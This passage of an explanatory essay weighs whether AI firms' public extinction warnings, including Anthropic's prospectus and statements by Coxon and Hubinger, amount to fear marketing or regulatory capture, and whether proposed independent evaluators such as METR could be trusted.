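Some critics think such publicity helps AI companies. A warning that a product could destroy humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which could attract customers and investors. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's support for Coxon as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing" before the share sale. Altman had already accused Anthropic of fear marketing over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document that describes a share sale to investors, seemed to combine both messages,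 explaining how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion and warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The prospectus is poor evidence for the charge, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to list every serious risk it knows of. Coxon is even less likely to have been marketing the company. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, so he gave up money that a successful sale could have brought him. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of the same recklessness.

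Hubinger still worked for Anthropic and had more reason to protect its interests. But he had said similar things for years, including in a 2022 talk, before the company sold a chatbot. Hinton has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and he left Google to speak freely about it. These histories suggest that the beliefs are sincere, but the publicity may still have helped Anthropic, since sincere warnings can also be good advertising.

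The financial evidence is mixed. Markets fell after the four companies endorsed a potential pause, and some customers worried about delays to future models. A sales campaign would not aim for either result. In September, Olson wrote that observers expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. It raised less than that, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which was still far more than the $965 billion that Newton gave as its value that month. Revenue, new models and stock market conditions could explain either difference, so the figures cannot show whether the warnings raised or lowered the valuation.

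Lambert's remark that fear sells is about the attention a frightening story brings to whoever tells it, including newspapers and people who post on X. The story doesn't necessarily bring customers to the company it describes. This matters for the scrutiny effect, because fear that spreads without hurting a company's sales gives that company little reason to change.

Other critics accept that the warnings are sincere but think a slowdown would protect the companies already ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He and the investor Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, another investor, said that Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long run. Some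 of those who object have commercial interests too. Many businesses use cheaper open models, mostly from China, and Olson notes that attempts to control AI could lead to restrictions on those models.

The critics also doubt that the proposed evaluators would be independent. Anthropic has suggested METR, which examined OpenAI's July incident, but sceptics point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. If Anthropic's rivals do not trust the evaluator, its reports will do little to persuade them that Anthropic has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that companies find it harder to stop together when they cannot reliably see what the others are doing.

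Supporters of pacing reply that a developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, which is why the July petition called for government action. Their self-interest does not make that argument wrong. The details of a rule are better evidence of whom it protects than the motives of the people proposing it. A limit on only the most advanced models would restrict the leading developers first and give smaller ones time to catch up, whereas a ban on Chinese open models, or expensive licences for every developer, would mainly protect the leaders. Either approach could be called a slowdown, and the September calls mostly left open which one to adopt.
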